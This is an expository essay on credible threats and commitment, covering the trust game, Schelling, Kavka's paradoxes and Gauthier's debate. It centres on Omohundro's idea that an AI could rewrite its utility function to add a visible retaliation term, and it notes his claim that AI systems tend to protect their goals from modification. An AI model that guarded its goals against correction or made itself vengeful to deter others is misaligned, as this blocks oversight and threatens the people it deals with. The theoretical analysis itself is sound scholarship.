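# Credible commitment through verifiable goals: retaliation terms, program equilibrium and human anger

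## Why costly threats are not believed, and the proposal to change one's own goals

In game theory, a threat is credible if whoever makes it would want to carry it out when the time came, and the other side believes it for that reason. Many threats fail this test because punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off and comes too late to prevent the harm, so an agent that cares only about its own gains has no reason to go through with it. For example, a shop that vows to take every pencil thief to court would spend far more on lawyers than the pencil is worth, and a thief who knows this can ignore the vow.

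An agent whose threats are not believed could change its own goals so that it wants revenge even at a loss, and then convince others that it has done so. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) suggested this in passing in *The Basic AI Drives*, while arguing about how advanced AI systems would behave. The problem is older and belongs to game theory, which studies situations where one agent's best action depends on what it expects others to do, and theirs on what they expect of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of kicking a person down a hill. Unlike a rock, the person may see the kick coming and will probably respond.

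### The trust game

A simple game between two players, Self and Other, can show why costly threats fail. The economists Friedman and Singh (2009) base their study of revenge, *Equilibrium vengeance*, on this game. Self moves first and can either opt out, in which case both get 0, or trust Other. If Self trusts him and Other cooperates, both get 1. If Other betrays him, Other gets 2 and Self loses 1. Paying a stranger in advance for goods is roughly this kind of situation.

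These numbers are material payoffs, meaning what each player gains or loses as measured by its original goals (money, fitness, resources), excluding any satisfaction from harming others. A utility function is the numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent acts to maximise. The two coincide for an agent that cares only about its own material payoff. Friedman and Singh distinguish them because an agent with a taste for revenge gets utility from revenge but no material benefit.

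Suppose for now that both players have ordinary goals, meaning that each wants only its own material payoff. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then stepping back to the one before. Other moves last. Once Self has trusted him, he can get 1 by cooperating or 2 by betraying, so he betrays. Self can predict this and opts out, because trusting would bring −1 and opting out brings 0. Both players end with 0, although each would have got 1 if Self had trusted Other and Other had cooperated. A promise from Other would not help, since he would have the same reason to break it once Self had trusted him.

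The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. If Self alone switched to trusting, its payoff would drop from 0 to −1. If Other alone resolved to cooperate, he would still get 0, because Self never gives him the chance. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason this property matters. If all the players believed a prediction that lacked it, at least one of them would prefer to do something else, so they could not all believe the prediction.

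### Adding a punishment

Friedman and Singh add a last move in which Self, after a betrayal, can inflict a harm h on Other. Each unit of harm lowers Self's own payoff by c, so the whole punishment lowers it by ch. In the example used here, c is one half and the only punishment available is a harm of 2, which lowers Self's payoff by 1.

| What happens | Self | Other | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
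| Self opts out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self trusts, Other cooperates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Self trusts, Other betrays, Self lets it pass | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Self trusts, Other betrays, Self punishes | −2 | 0 | −2 |

If Other expected the punishment, he would cooperate, since betrayal would leave him with 0 and cooperation gives him 1. But backward induction now starts one step later, with Self's decision after a betrayal. Self already has −1, and punishing would reduce that to −2 without undoing anything. A Self with ordinary goals therefore does not punish. Other knows this, so the rest of the induction gives the same result as before. This holds for any payoffs where punishing lowers Self's own payoff, because the best amount of punishment for such a Self is then zero.

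Game theorists needed a second concept because the following pair of plans is also a Nash equilibrium: Self trusts and will punish any betrayal, while Other cooperates. Other would lose by betraying, and Self would not gain by dropping the plan to punish, because Other never betrays. The definition of Nash equilibrium considers only what each player would gain or lose by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays the same, and a threat that is never carried out does not lower Self's payoff.

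A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every planned move would still be best if its turn came. The plan to punish fails this test, because after an actual betrayal Self would do better to let it pass. The equilibrium in which Self opts out remains. The economist Reinhard Selten developed this stricter concept. Myerson recounts that early game theory tended to reduce a game to a single round in which all players choose complete plans at once. That simplification hides questions of timing, which matter because a player may plan a threat but have no reason to carry it out when the time comes. Selten remarked in 1964 that the prevailing approach had assumed away the problem of how people commit themselves to threats and promises, and he credited another economist, Thomas Schelling, with raising it.

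### The advantage of binding oneself

A commitment is any step that fixes, before the other side moves, what an agent will later do or want. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he came upon the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work, before he wrote it up. The central claim of his *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Giving up an option can help an agent when somebody else is watching and adjusting to what the agent is likely to do, whereas an agent acting alone gains nothing by it, because it can ignore any option it doesn't want.

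In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer therefore makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would now leave him worse off than walking away; at $17,000, he would lose $2,000. He shows the seller the contract. The seller must now choose between $16,000 and no sale, and he will sell unless he is angry enough to keep the house out of spite.

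Schelling points out that the seller can undo this commitment. The seller can explain to the third party that the house is about to sell for $16,000, so the bet will pay nothing, and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer. The third party has good reason to accept. Betting with many people at once would make the commitment firmer, because rounding them all up might be too expensive.

Threats need this kind of support more than most bargaining positions do. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may only be reporting what would be in its interest. Schelling distinguishes such threats from threats to do something the threatener would have no incentive to do, either before the event or after it. The threatener may still have an incentive to bind itself to the act, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, and a threat is more likely to succeed if the punishment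 is certain to follow defiance. The punishment doesn't have to hurt the other side more than it hurts the punisher. Schelling thinks a driver's threat to smash his new car into someone's old one may well work if the other driver believes it.

The trust game shows what an agent gains by binding itself. Moving last hurts Self in this game because Other can predict what Self will do. Schelling uses a phrase from accident law to describe commitment, saying that it leaves the other party with the "last clear chance" to decide the outcome. If Self could fix its response to betrayal beforehand, Other would in effect be choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0, and he would choose 1.

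### Three ways to commit

Self might do this by removing the option of letting a betrayal pass. Cortez, for example, landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships where the Aztecs could see it. His soldiers could no longer retreat, so they had to fight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Aztecs withdrew into the hills, but partly because they reasoned that a commander so willing to give up his escape must have good grounds for expecting to win, not just because his soldiers had to fight. A clearer example is Schelling's driver, who speeds up until he can no longer stop. The other driver, if he notices, has to give way.

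Self might also hand the decision to a device or a delegate. A time lock on a bank vault makes it pointless to threaten the clerk, who cannot open the vault. A delegate can serve the same purpose if his instructions or interests differ from those of the person who sends him. A private motorist's threat to sue over a small accident is not very convincing, but his insurance company's is, because the company has a reputation to maintain for future accidents. Schelling also describes an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs.

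Self can also keep both the option and the decision but change what it wants. The house buyer did this from the outside, by making a bet. He could still pay $17,000, and nobody else was deciding for him, but he no longer wanted to. His underlying goal was still to come out ahead in money, but the bet changed the consequences of paying that price. Armies that shoot deserters influence their soldiers in the same way, making retreat unattractive where they cannot make it impossible. The boundaries between these methods are not sharp, and other writers draw them a little differently. The lecture outline *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, for instance, groups delegation with burnt bridges as ways of reducing one's freedom of action and lists the manipulation of payoffs separately.

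An agent could in principle go further and change how it ranks the consequences, leaving the consequences themselves alone. Schelling comes close to this idea when he discusses ways to make a costly threat believable. One is to pretend to have a desire for revenge so strong that it outweighs the damage to oneself, an option he calls "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful." Everyone else, he says, must find some other way to commit. He treats vengefulness as a trait that a person either has or lacks, which is a fair assumption about people, since they cannot rewrite their wants before a negotiation. The assumption may not hold for a machine that can modify its own program.

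### Omohundro's proposal

*The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008, is about such machines. Omohundro argues there that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them, including a tendency to protect their utility functions from modification. An agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now, and by that standard a future self with different goals will usually do worse. In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave at the conference in March 2008, he imagines an arsonist persuading an agent that loves books to burn them. By the agent's current goals, burning books is worse than merely failing to collect any more.

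In the talk, however, Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for every moment in which the function stored inside it has the value zero. Or the function might take up so much storage that deleting a part the agent never expects to use is worth the risk. Omohundro considers both cases unlikely in practice. He finds the third more interesting and credits it to Carl Shulman, whose comments had already led him to add to the paper. In a conflict, an agent may add to its utility function a term that values retribution against whoever has harmed it, even when retaliating sets back its other goals, and then reveal the new function to its opponent. An opponent who sees that the agent would now want to retaliate may decide not to attack.

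Such an addition to a utility function is called a retaliation term. It rewards the agent for harming whoever has wronged it, even when doing so lowers its own material payoff. The size the term needs to be can be calculated from the payoff the agent would lose and the harm involved. The trust game shows why an agent with ordinary goals might want one. With its original utility function, Self opts out and gets 0. If Self adopts a term strong enough to make it prefer punishing a betrayal, and Other knows this, Other cooperates. Self can then safely trust him and gets a material payoff of 1, as measured by its original goals.

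The exception follows from the same reasoning as the rule, because Self still judges the change by its present goals, and here the change serves them better. On Omohundro's account, the change can help because a utility function is stored physically, where others may be able to inspect it. If nobody could see it, changing it would affect only the agent's own later choices, and would normally make them serve its present goals less well. If an opponent can see it, the change also affects what the opponent does. Simply resolving to behave vengefully while keeping the old goals would therefore not be enough, because after a betrayal Self would have the same reason as ever to abandon the resolution, and Other would know that.

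Omohundro offers this as a possibility, without a worked-out game. The paper adds that the opponent has to believe what the agent reveals, a condition missing from the few sentences in the talk, and he concedes that this brings further complexities. This condition is hard to meet, because an agent with ordinary goals would also like others to think it vengeful. Other therefore learns very little from a bare announcement. Schelling had advised the house buyer to make his claim true because true things are easier to prove than false ones. A doctor can vouch for someone's health, and audited books can show a firm's costs. It is much less clear what could verify a goal, although a program that others can read is an obvious candidate.

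Without such proof, the retaliation term gains Self nothing. Other would still betray Self if trusted, so if Self realised this, it would opt out and get 0, as before. If Self wrongly thought it had convinced Other, it would trust him and be betrayed. Because it now really wanted revenge, it would then punish him at a further loss to itself, ending at −2 instead of the −1 it would have got with its old goals.

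## How a retaliation term deters: the model and a worked example

Suppose that Other can read Self's utility function without error. We can then work out how large a retaliation term must be to deter betrayal and what Self loses by having it. The trust game is the same as before, except that after a betrayal Self can now inflict any amount of harm h on Other, and each unit still lowers Self's own payoff by c.

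Friedman and Singh give Self a term that applies only if Other betrays it. Self's utility is then

U = y + v ln h

where y is its material payoff, ln is the natural logarithm and v is a number that measures how vengeful Self is. A betrayal leaves Self with −1, less whatever it spends on punishment, so

U = −1 − ch + v ln h

If Other cooperates, or if Self opts out, the term is absent and utility is the same as material payoff.

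Because the harm term is logarithmic, each additional unit of harm adds less to Self's utility than the one before. The marginal gain is v/h, while each unit always reduces Self's material payoff by c. Self therefore keeps adding harm until v/h equals c, which happens at h = v/c. At that point Self has given up c times v/c, or v, so v is the amount of material payoff that Self will give up for revenge.

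Other can do the same calculation. He gets 2 − v/c if he betrays and 1 if he cooperates, so he cooperates if v is greater than c. With c at one half, the results are as follows.

| v | Harm after a betrayal | Self ends with | Other ends with | Other's choice if trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Betray |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 1.2 | Betray |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0.8 | Cooperate |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | −2 | Cooperate |

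At v = 0.6, a betrayer ends with 0.8, less than the 1 he would get by cooperating, so Self can safely trust him. The plan to punish is now subgame perfect, because this Self would carry it out.

### Wanting revenge and doing enough harm

The row for v = 0.4 shows that wanting revenge is not enough to deter Other. Self would punish a betrayer, at a loss of 0.4, but Other would still end up 0.2 better off than if he had cooperated. If Self ever trusts by mistake, a term this weak is worse than none, because it adds to the loss without preventing the betrayal.

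Deterrence therefore requires that Self want to retaliate and that the harm exceed Other's gain from betrayal. The logarithmic term ensures the first condition whenever v is above zero. Since ln h falls without limit as h approaches zero, Self will always do some harm. The threshold v > c applies only to the second condition.

The threshold rises with Other's gain from betrayal. Friedman and Singh show that if betrayal gives Other a payoff of τ instead of 2, v must exceed c(τ − 1), where τ − 1 is what he gains by betraying instead of cooperating. At τ = 2.5, v must be above 0.75. The formula doesn't include Self's own loss, so an agent that matched its revenge to that loss would be using the wrong measure. In these games, though, its revenge would be more than enough to deter Other. Friedman and Singh consider only cases where cooperation gives the two players more in total than betrayal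 does, so Self always loses more than Other gains. With the original payoff of 2, an eye for an eye would inflict a harm of 2, when anything above 1 would deter him.

A smaller term is enough if punishing takes little sacrifice or if the players expect to meet again. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, point out that the victim in a small group can tell the others, who then deal with someone else with little loss to anyone but the culprit. They also consider repeated dealings. Suppose that the players will swap roles from time to time and that Other expects Self to repay his present choice in kind. Let δ, between 0 and 1, stand for how likely and how soon the repayment is. Other then cooperates if δ is greater than (c − v)/(2c − v). With c at one half, δ must be above 1/2 for an ordinary Self, but only above 1/6 for a Self with v = 0.4, a term too weak to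 deter in a single meeting between strangers.

### The price of accidents

If Other never made mistakes, Self would never have to carry out its threat, and a huge term would cost it no more than a small one. But people oversleep and get stuck in traffic. A tremble is an unintended move, made with a small probability e. When Other betrays by accident, Self punishes him all the same, because the term responds to what he did. A trusting Self gets 1 with probability 1 − e and −1 − v with probability e, so on average it gets

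1 − (2 + v)e

If Other betrays by accident 5% of the time, Self averages 0.87 at v = 0.6 and 0.80 at v = 2. Other tries to cooperate in both cases, so the stronger term gives Self no benefit and increases its loss from each accident. It also lowers Other's average from 0.99 to 0.85. Friedman and Singh give a slightly lower average for Self at v = 2, 0.76, because they assume that Self also makes mistakes and opts out 5% of the time when it means to trust.

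Under perfect visibility, then, the smallest sufficient term is best. Without accidents, Self's payoff is 0 when v is below the threshold and 1 when it is above. With accidents, the payoff above the threshold falls as v increases. A larger term can still be worth having, since trusting Other beats opting out as long as e is less than 1/(2 + v). At v = 2, this holds if accidents happen less than a quarter of the time.

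A retaliation term barely large enough to deter is risky, however, if Self is unsure how much Other would gain by betraying it. Suppose that half of the people Self meets would get 2 from a betrayal and half would get 2.5, and that Self can't tell them apart. At v = 0.6, the harm of 1.2 deters only the first half. If Self trusts everyone, it gets 0.87 from the first half and about −1.47 from the second, or −0.30 on average, which is worse than never trusting anyone. At v = 0.8, the harm is 1.6, everyone tries to cooperate, and Self gets 0.86. The larger term lowers Self's payoff by only 0.01 with people the smaller one would have deterred. Imperfect perception can be another reason for a larger term, which matters for whether vengeful preferences survive in the long run.

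### What should trigger the term

In both papers, Friedman and Singh make Self vengeful only towards someone who betrays its trust, and otherwise give it ordinary goals. This condition is essential because Other is deterred only by the extra harm he suffers if he betrays. Suppose instead that Self enjoyed harming Other whatever he did, and could also harm him after he cooperated. At v = 0.6, Self would inflict 1.2 in either case. Other would end up with −0.2 if he cooperated and 0.8 if he betrayed, so he would betray. The harm would lower both payoffs equally and leave the difference between them unchanged.

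A term could also respond to how the payoffs compare. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, which Friedman and Singh discuss, a person's utility falls as another's payoff rises above their own, regardless of how the other got ahead. Someone with such preferences may well punish a betrayer in the trust game, since betrayal leaves Other ahead by 3. But they would resent a person who got ahead by luck just as much, and might give up some of their own payoff to harm him too. Punishing the lucky person is wasteful as deterrence, because he could not have avoided it by behaving better.

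Other economists make the trigger depend on what one player believes about the other's intentions, which would spare people who betray by accident. If Self could always recognise accidents and excused them, it would get 0.90 on average in the example with 5% accidents, whatever the size of v. But a deliberate betrayer would then have a reason to make his betrayal look like an accident. If he could do so half of the time, he would expect only half of the harm, and v would have to exceed 1 instead of 0.5 to deter him. Excusing accidents is still worthwhile in this case, provided that Self never punishes one, but it isn't if betrayers can nearly always fake an accident, because no reasonable amount of harm would then make up for the unpunished betrayals.

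### Proportionate harm, all-or-nothing harm and caps

The logarithm makes Self's revenge proportionate, in that it stops at a definite amount that grows with v. Friedman and Singh chose the logarithm for convenience. Their main results need only that harm and cost both rise with v and can vary over a wide enough range.

A linear term behaves very differently. Suppose that every unit of harm is worth r to Self. After a betrayal its utility is

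U = −1 + (r − c)h

If r is less than c, Self does nothing. If r is even slightly greater than c, Self gains more from each further unit of harm than it gives up, so it inflicts as much as it can. With c at one half, a Self with r = 0.51 would give up everything it had to avenge one betrayal. A linear term therefore needs a cap. With a cap of 1.2 units of harm, Self gives up 0.6, the same amount as with the logarithmic term at v = 0.6. The two conditions for deterrence now depend on different parameters, with r determining whether Self retaliates and the cap determining whether the retaliation is large enough.

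The two designs give different results when punishing takes more or less from Self than it expected. Suppose c, the amount Self gives up per unit of harm, is 0.7 instead of 0.5. With the logarithmic term, Self would still give up 0.6, but this would now inflict a harm of only about 0.86, so Other betrays. With a cap of 1.2 and r = 2, Self would still inflict the full 1.2, giving up 0.84, so Other cooperates. If c fell to 0.1, the logarithmic term would produce a harm of 6, while the capped term would still produce 1.2. The logarithmic term therefore fixes how much Self gives up, while the capped term fixes how much Other suffers. Since only the harm affects Other's choice, a capped term with a generous r seems better for deterrence, unless punishing could take so much from Self that it needs protection from its own threat.

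If Self's utility rewards harming Other, Self may come to welcome being wronged. At v = 3 and c = 0.5, a betrayal followed by full revenge gives Self a utility of −4 + 3 ln 6, or about 1.38, even though it loses 4 materially. Cooperation gives it only 1. Friedman and Singh avoid this problem by using material payoffs to work out whether Self will trust Other, but an agent that maximised U in everything it did would have a reason to provoke betrayals. Subtracting a fixed amount from the term whenever a betrayal occurs removes that reason, provided the amount is large enough that even full revenge leaves Self with less utility than cooperation. The subtraction doesn't change which h is best, so the threat stays the same.

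### Managers with goals other than profit

Economists have studied a similar move in business, where the owner of a firm can hire a manager and pay him to pursue something other than profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, consider two competing firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner tells his manager to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

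and each manager knows the other's contract. The managers then decide how much to produce. Since profit is revenue minus costs, this mixture equals revenue minus α times costs. A manager with an α below 1 therefore behaves as though production were cheaper than it is, and produces more.

In a market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make, Fershtman and Judd's formulas give these results.

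| Managers' goals | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| Only the first is rewarded for sales (α = 0.625) | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| Both are rewarded for sales (α = 0.7) | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

In the second row, the first manager acts as if a unit cost 25. His rival knows he will produce more, and so cuts output from 20 to 15. The first owner earns more than if he had told his manager to maximise profit, for the same reason that adopting a retaliation term helps Self achieve its original goals. In the third row, which is the equilibrium, both owners have made their managers aggressive and both earn less than if they had both rewarded profit alone. But if only one owner went back to rewarding profit alone, he would earn just 256. A similar problem arises when several agents can commit to retaliation terms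 that oppose one another.

A reward for sales is unconditional, like the spite that failed to deter Other in the trust game. It works here because a rival facing an aggressive seller does best to produce less. When the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, one firm will respond to the other's price increase by raising its own. Fershtman and Judd find that the owners then set α above 1, which makes their managers less aggressive, and that both firms earn more. The change of goals that helps therefore depends on how the other side will respond. In the quantity model with many firms, the advantage disappears and α approaches 1.

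Fershtman and Judd also explain why an owner might change his manager's goals instead of just telling him how much to produce. In their model, the owner writes the contract before market conditions are known, and the manager chooses output once he knows them. A fixed order to produce 24 units would commit the manager to producing too much if demand turned out to be weak. Changed goals commit him to being aggressive but still let him adjust to market conditions. This is also a reason to prefer a retaliation term to a device that carries out one fixed punishment, at least where the costs of punishing are hard to foresee.

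The loss in the third row comes partly from the narrow choice of contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove in *Observable Contracts* that if both sides' contracts are common knowledge, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome of a game the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the example, the firms could each produce 15 and earn 450, and they cannot both do better.

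Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, explain why richer contracts can achieve much more. A reward for sales makes a manager produce more at every level of his rival's output, but it does not change how strongly he reacts when the rival produces more. A contract that also depends on the rival's results can change this reaction. If one manager would match every unit the other firm produced, the other firm would earn most by stopping at 15, because each further unit would bring another onto the market. Such a contract is much closer to a retaliation term than a plain reward for sales is, because the extra output comes only if the rival expands first.

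All of these results depend on the rival being able to see the contract. Polo and Tedeschi report that the economist Katz found that hidden contracts lose most of their strategic effect. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* adds that a firm that shows its contract must also be able to guarantee that no secret agreement lies behind it.

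## Whether it is rational to adopt and carry out a costly threat

An agent adopts a retaliation term because it expects its new behaviour to serve its old goals better. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that this sounds like a contradiction. If different behaviour would serve the old goals better, an agent with those goals should already behave that way, so it has no need to change them.

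They answer that other agents may respond to the goals themselves. They imagine a villain who holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that shows what you want. Unless you adopt the goals he names, he will shoot you and then destroy everything you value. Behaving as if you had those goals would not help, because he can see whether you have them. Your best behaviour therefore includes changing your goals.

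Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI system would want to change its utility function: it expects the change to lead to better outcomes as judged by its old function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe its utility function at least in part. They think the first condition is probably sufficient, but that it will rarely hold without the other two. For example, an agent far more powerful than all others would have little reason to change, because it would not need them to treat it well.

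The trust game meets all three conditions if Other can read Self's goals. Suppose again that the only punishment available lowers Other's payoff by 2 and Self's by 1, and that Other betrays by accident 5% of the time. If Other knows that Self will punish every betrayal, Self gets 1 in 95% of games and −2 in the rest, or 0.85 on average. If Other knows that Self will let betrayals pass, Self has to opt out and gets 0.

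The first condition is less safe if an agent changes its goals more than once, because it judges each change by the goals it has at the time. Miller and colleagues describe two agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, that form an alliance by changing their goals so that both value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip agent has agreed to both changes and now hates what it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goals.

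### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Philosophers argued about a similar problem during the Cold War. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't rely on a bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose it. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race. The nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

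Kavka argues that it can be right for this nation to form the intention to retaliate, even though it would be wrong to act on it. Most people would reject this, since they think a man who plans a murder is about as bad as one who commits it, even if his victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka replies that an intention normally matters only because of the act it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. If it works, it prevents the situation in which the nation would have to act on it. The nation may have no desire to retaliate, only a desire to have the intention, and it accepts a small risk of carrying it out.

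However, a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention. It sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, and an agent that intends to act against such reasons is either irrational or not good. If it pledged to retaliate, it would only be trying to form the intention. Kavka concludes that such an agent may have to corrupt itself deliberately, for instance through a re-education programme that leaves it caring more about retribution than about innocent lives.

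If nobody believes a defender's threat, the usual advice is to hand the decision to a delegate or a device. Kavka adds that the defender's own future self could also carry out the retaliation. Omohundro proposed something very similar for machines almost thirty years later. A person could become someone who would retaliate only through a slow process that would probably fail, so Kavka suggests bluffing in the meantime.

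### The toxin puzzle

Such an intention is hard to form even when it involves no moral question and no threat. In Kavka (1983), *The Toxin Puzzle*, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink.

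You would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars, so you would drink if you had to. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight, so you can't expect to drink, and without that expectation you don't intend to. Planning to change your mind later doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

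Kavka takes this to show that intentions are only partly under our control, because reasons for acting constrain them much as evidence constrains our beliefs. The million is a reason to intend to drink, but it isn't a reason to drink. Later writers disagree about what prevents the intention. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* argues that you can't form it because you believe today that you will have no motive tomorrow that could explain your drinking.

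The billionaire's terms forbid hypnosis and similar tricks, as well as giving yourself an extra reason to drink, for example by signing a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. Such a contract would otherwise solve the problem. Kavka mentions that a promise to yourself would also help if you were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never breaking one. People who want to deter an attack face no such restrictions, and a machine that could edit its utility function could make itself value keeping its promises to itself.

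### Gauthier's case for carrying out the threat

Suppose that Self somehow formed the intention to punish, and that Other believed it and meant to cooperate but betrayed Self by accident. Self now has −1 and will have −2 if it punishes. Kavka would say that Self was right to form the intention but now has no good reason to act on it.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed in a 1984 article, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. According to MacIntosh's (1991) account in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier argues that forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it serves the agent's aims best. He adds that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must also be rational, even though it serves none of the agent's aims when the time comes. MacIntosh remarks that this looks like inferring that something is true because its truth would be useful. But he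 allows that rationality may differ from truth here, since what counts as rational may depend on what serves an agent's aims.

The case for this view is easier to see in an example about promises from Gauthier (1994), *Assure and Threaten*. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to retire to Florida, so once you have helped me I will gain nothing by helping you. If I always do what is best for me at the time, you will foresee that I won't help you, and we will each harvest alone.

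Gauthier rejects the reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do in this situation. Being rational doesn't limit what I am able to do, as being a poor liar would, and nothing prevents me from helping you. If following my reasons regularly makes my life go worse than it could, he thinks I have misunderstood my reasons. I should compare whole courses of action that I could choose, such as sincerely promising to help and then helping. I might end up sincerely promising to help and then not helping, but I can't choose that as a single course of action.

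In the trust game, this means that Self should punish. Punishing every betrayal was its best policy, and the average payoff of 0.85 already includes the 5% of games that end at −2. On this view, being unlucky gives Self no reason to reconsider, because that would count the same loss twice.

MacIntosh disagrees, building on an objection by Mark Vorobej. When Self made the original calculation, the possible loss came with the large benefit of deterring Other. After the betrayal, only the loss remains, so Self has a different calculation to make. By Gauthier's own test, which is to choose the disposition that best serves one's aims, Self should now adopt a forgiving one. Vorobej adds that if retaliating will not be rational, the original intention was not rational either, because nobody can rationally intend an irrational act.

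Gauthier later narrowed his claim. According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier's 1994 theory supports keeping promises but no longer supports carrying out threats. Once you have helped me harvest, I can keep my promise and still be better off than if we had never made a deal. But once Other has betrayed Self, punishing leaves Self with −2, while opting out at the start would have given it 0. Self can justify the punishment only by the outcome that was likely when it made the threat, and it already knows that outcome did not happen.

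### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and that the resulting acts are still irrational. Gauthier discusses a version of this view, which he attributes to an imaginary objector who "might be" Parfit. If I could convince myself that I had good reason to return your help, I could sincerely promise to return it, and we would both benefit. It would therefore be rational to acquire this belief, even though it would be false. Similarly, if somebody offers me money to believe that the earth is flat, I have a reason to try to believe it, but the offer does not make the belief true.

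The philosopher David Lewis took the same position on deterrence. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he replies to Gauthier's charge that one can't consistently approve of a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency, because "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." It may be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. Unfortunately, if deterrence fails, forming the intention may cause the retaliation.

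Lewis seems to be right about the betrayed Self. Nothing it does now can affect whether Other was deterred, and −1 is better than −2. But Gauthier is right that an agent known to reason this way can't deter anyone by making a resolution. So on Lewis's view, Self can deter Other only by doing something to itself beforehand that its later reasoning can't undo.

This matters to Other because he has to predict what Self will do. If Gauthier is right, a perfectly rational Self that has resolved to punish will do so. If Lewis is right, Other should fear the threat only if Self has damaged its own rationality or passed control to something else. MacIntosh compares an irrevocable disposition to a doomsday machine inside a person's head. Switching on such a machine can be perfectly rational, because the person has a reason to do so at that moment, even if they would have no reason to retaliate later.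 But the machine would then retaliate regardless of what the person wanted, so MacIntosh doubts that the person would then be choosing to retaliate.

Lewis also stresses that few real threats raise this problem. It disappears if a bluff would work just as well, or if retaliation would do some good when the time came. He thought the paradox had nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States actually practised it. In the trust game, Self would have an ordinary reason to punish if other people were watching and might betray it later. Miller and colleagues suggest that reputation may be less useful to an agent that can edit its own goals. Such an agent could break its word and then regain trust by visibly changing its goals again, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation, and others know this.

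### What changes when the goals change

A retaliation term avoids much of this dispute. Suppose Self has added a term worth 1.5 if it punishes a betrayer. After the accident, letting it pass gives Self a utility of −1, while punishing gives it −2 + 1.5, or −0.5. Self punishes because that is now what it most wants. It hasn't damaged its reasoning, and it doesn't have to believe anything false. Kavka's obstacle also disappears, because Self has a reason to punish and so can intend to.

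MacIntosh reached this conclusion in 1991. He thinks Gauthier and his critics went wrong by treating an agent's preferences as fixed. In his view, it is rational for an agent to acquire new preferences if having them would better serve its present ones, and then to act on the new ones. The agent would not change back after an attack, he argues, because it now wants retaliation, and giving up that preference would prevent it. His exception is a case where a paternalist offers to retaliate on the agent's behalf if the agent becomes a pacifist.

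MacIntosh argues that it can be rational to serve a goal by giving it up, odd as that may seem, because rational agents aim to bring about what they want, not necessarily to enjoy it. People make wills because they want their families to have the money, although they know they won't be there to see it.

Lewis had considered the idea in a footnote and objected that acting on an implanted desire that clashes with your other desires is rational only in a minimal sense, because it doesn't serve your desires as a whole. This problem would arise in the example if the term were worth only 0.8. Punishing would then give Self −1.2, so Self would want revenge but would do better, even by its new goals, to let the betrayal pass. MacIntosh's answer is to revise the entire preference ranking so that retaliation comes first after an attack. For an agent that maximises a single utility function, this only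 requires the term to be large enough.

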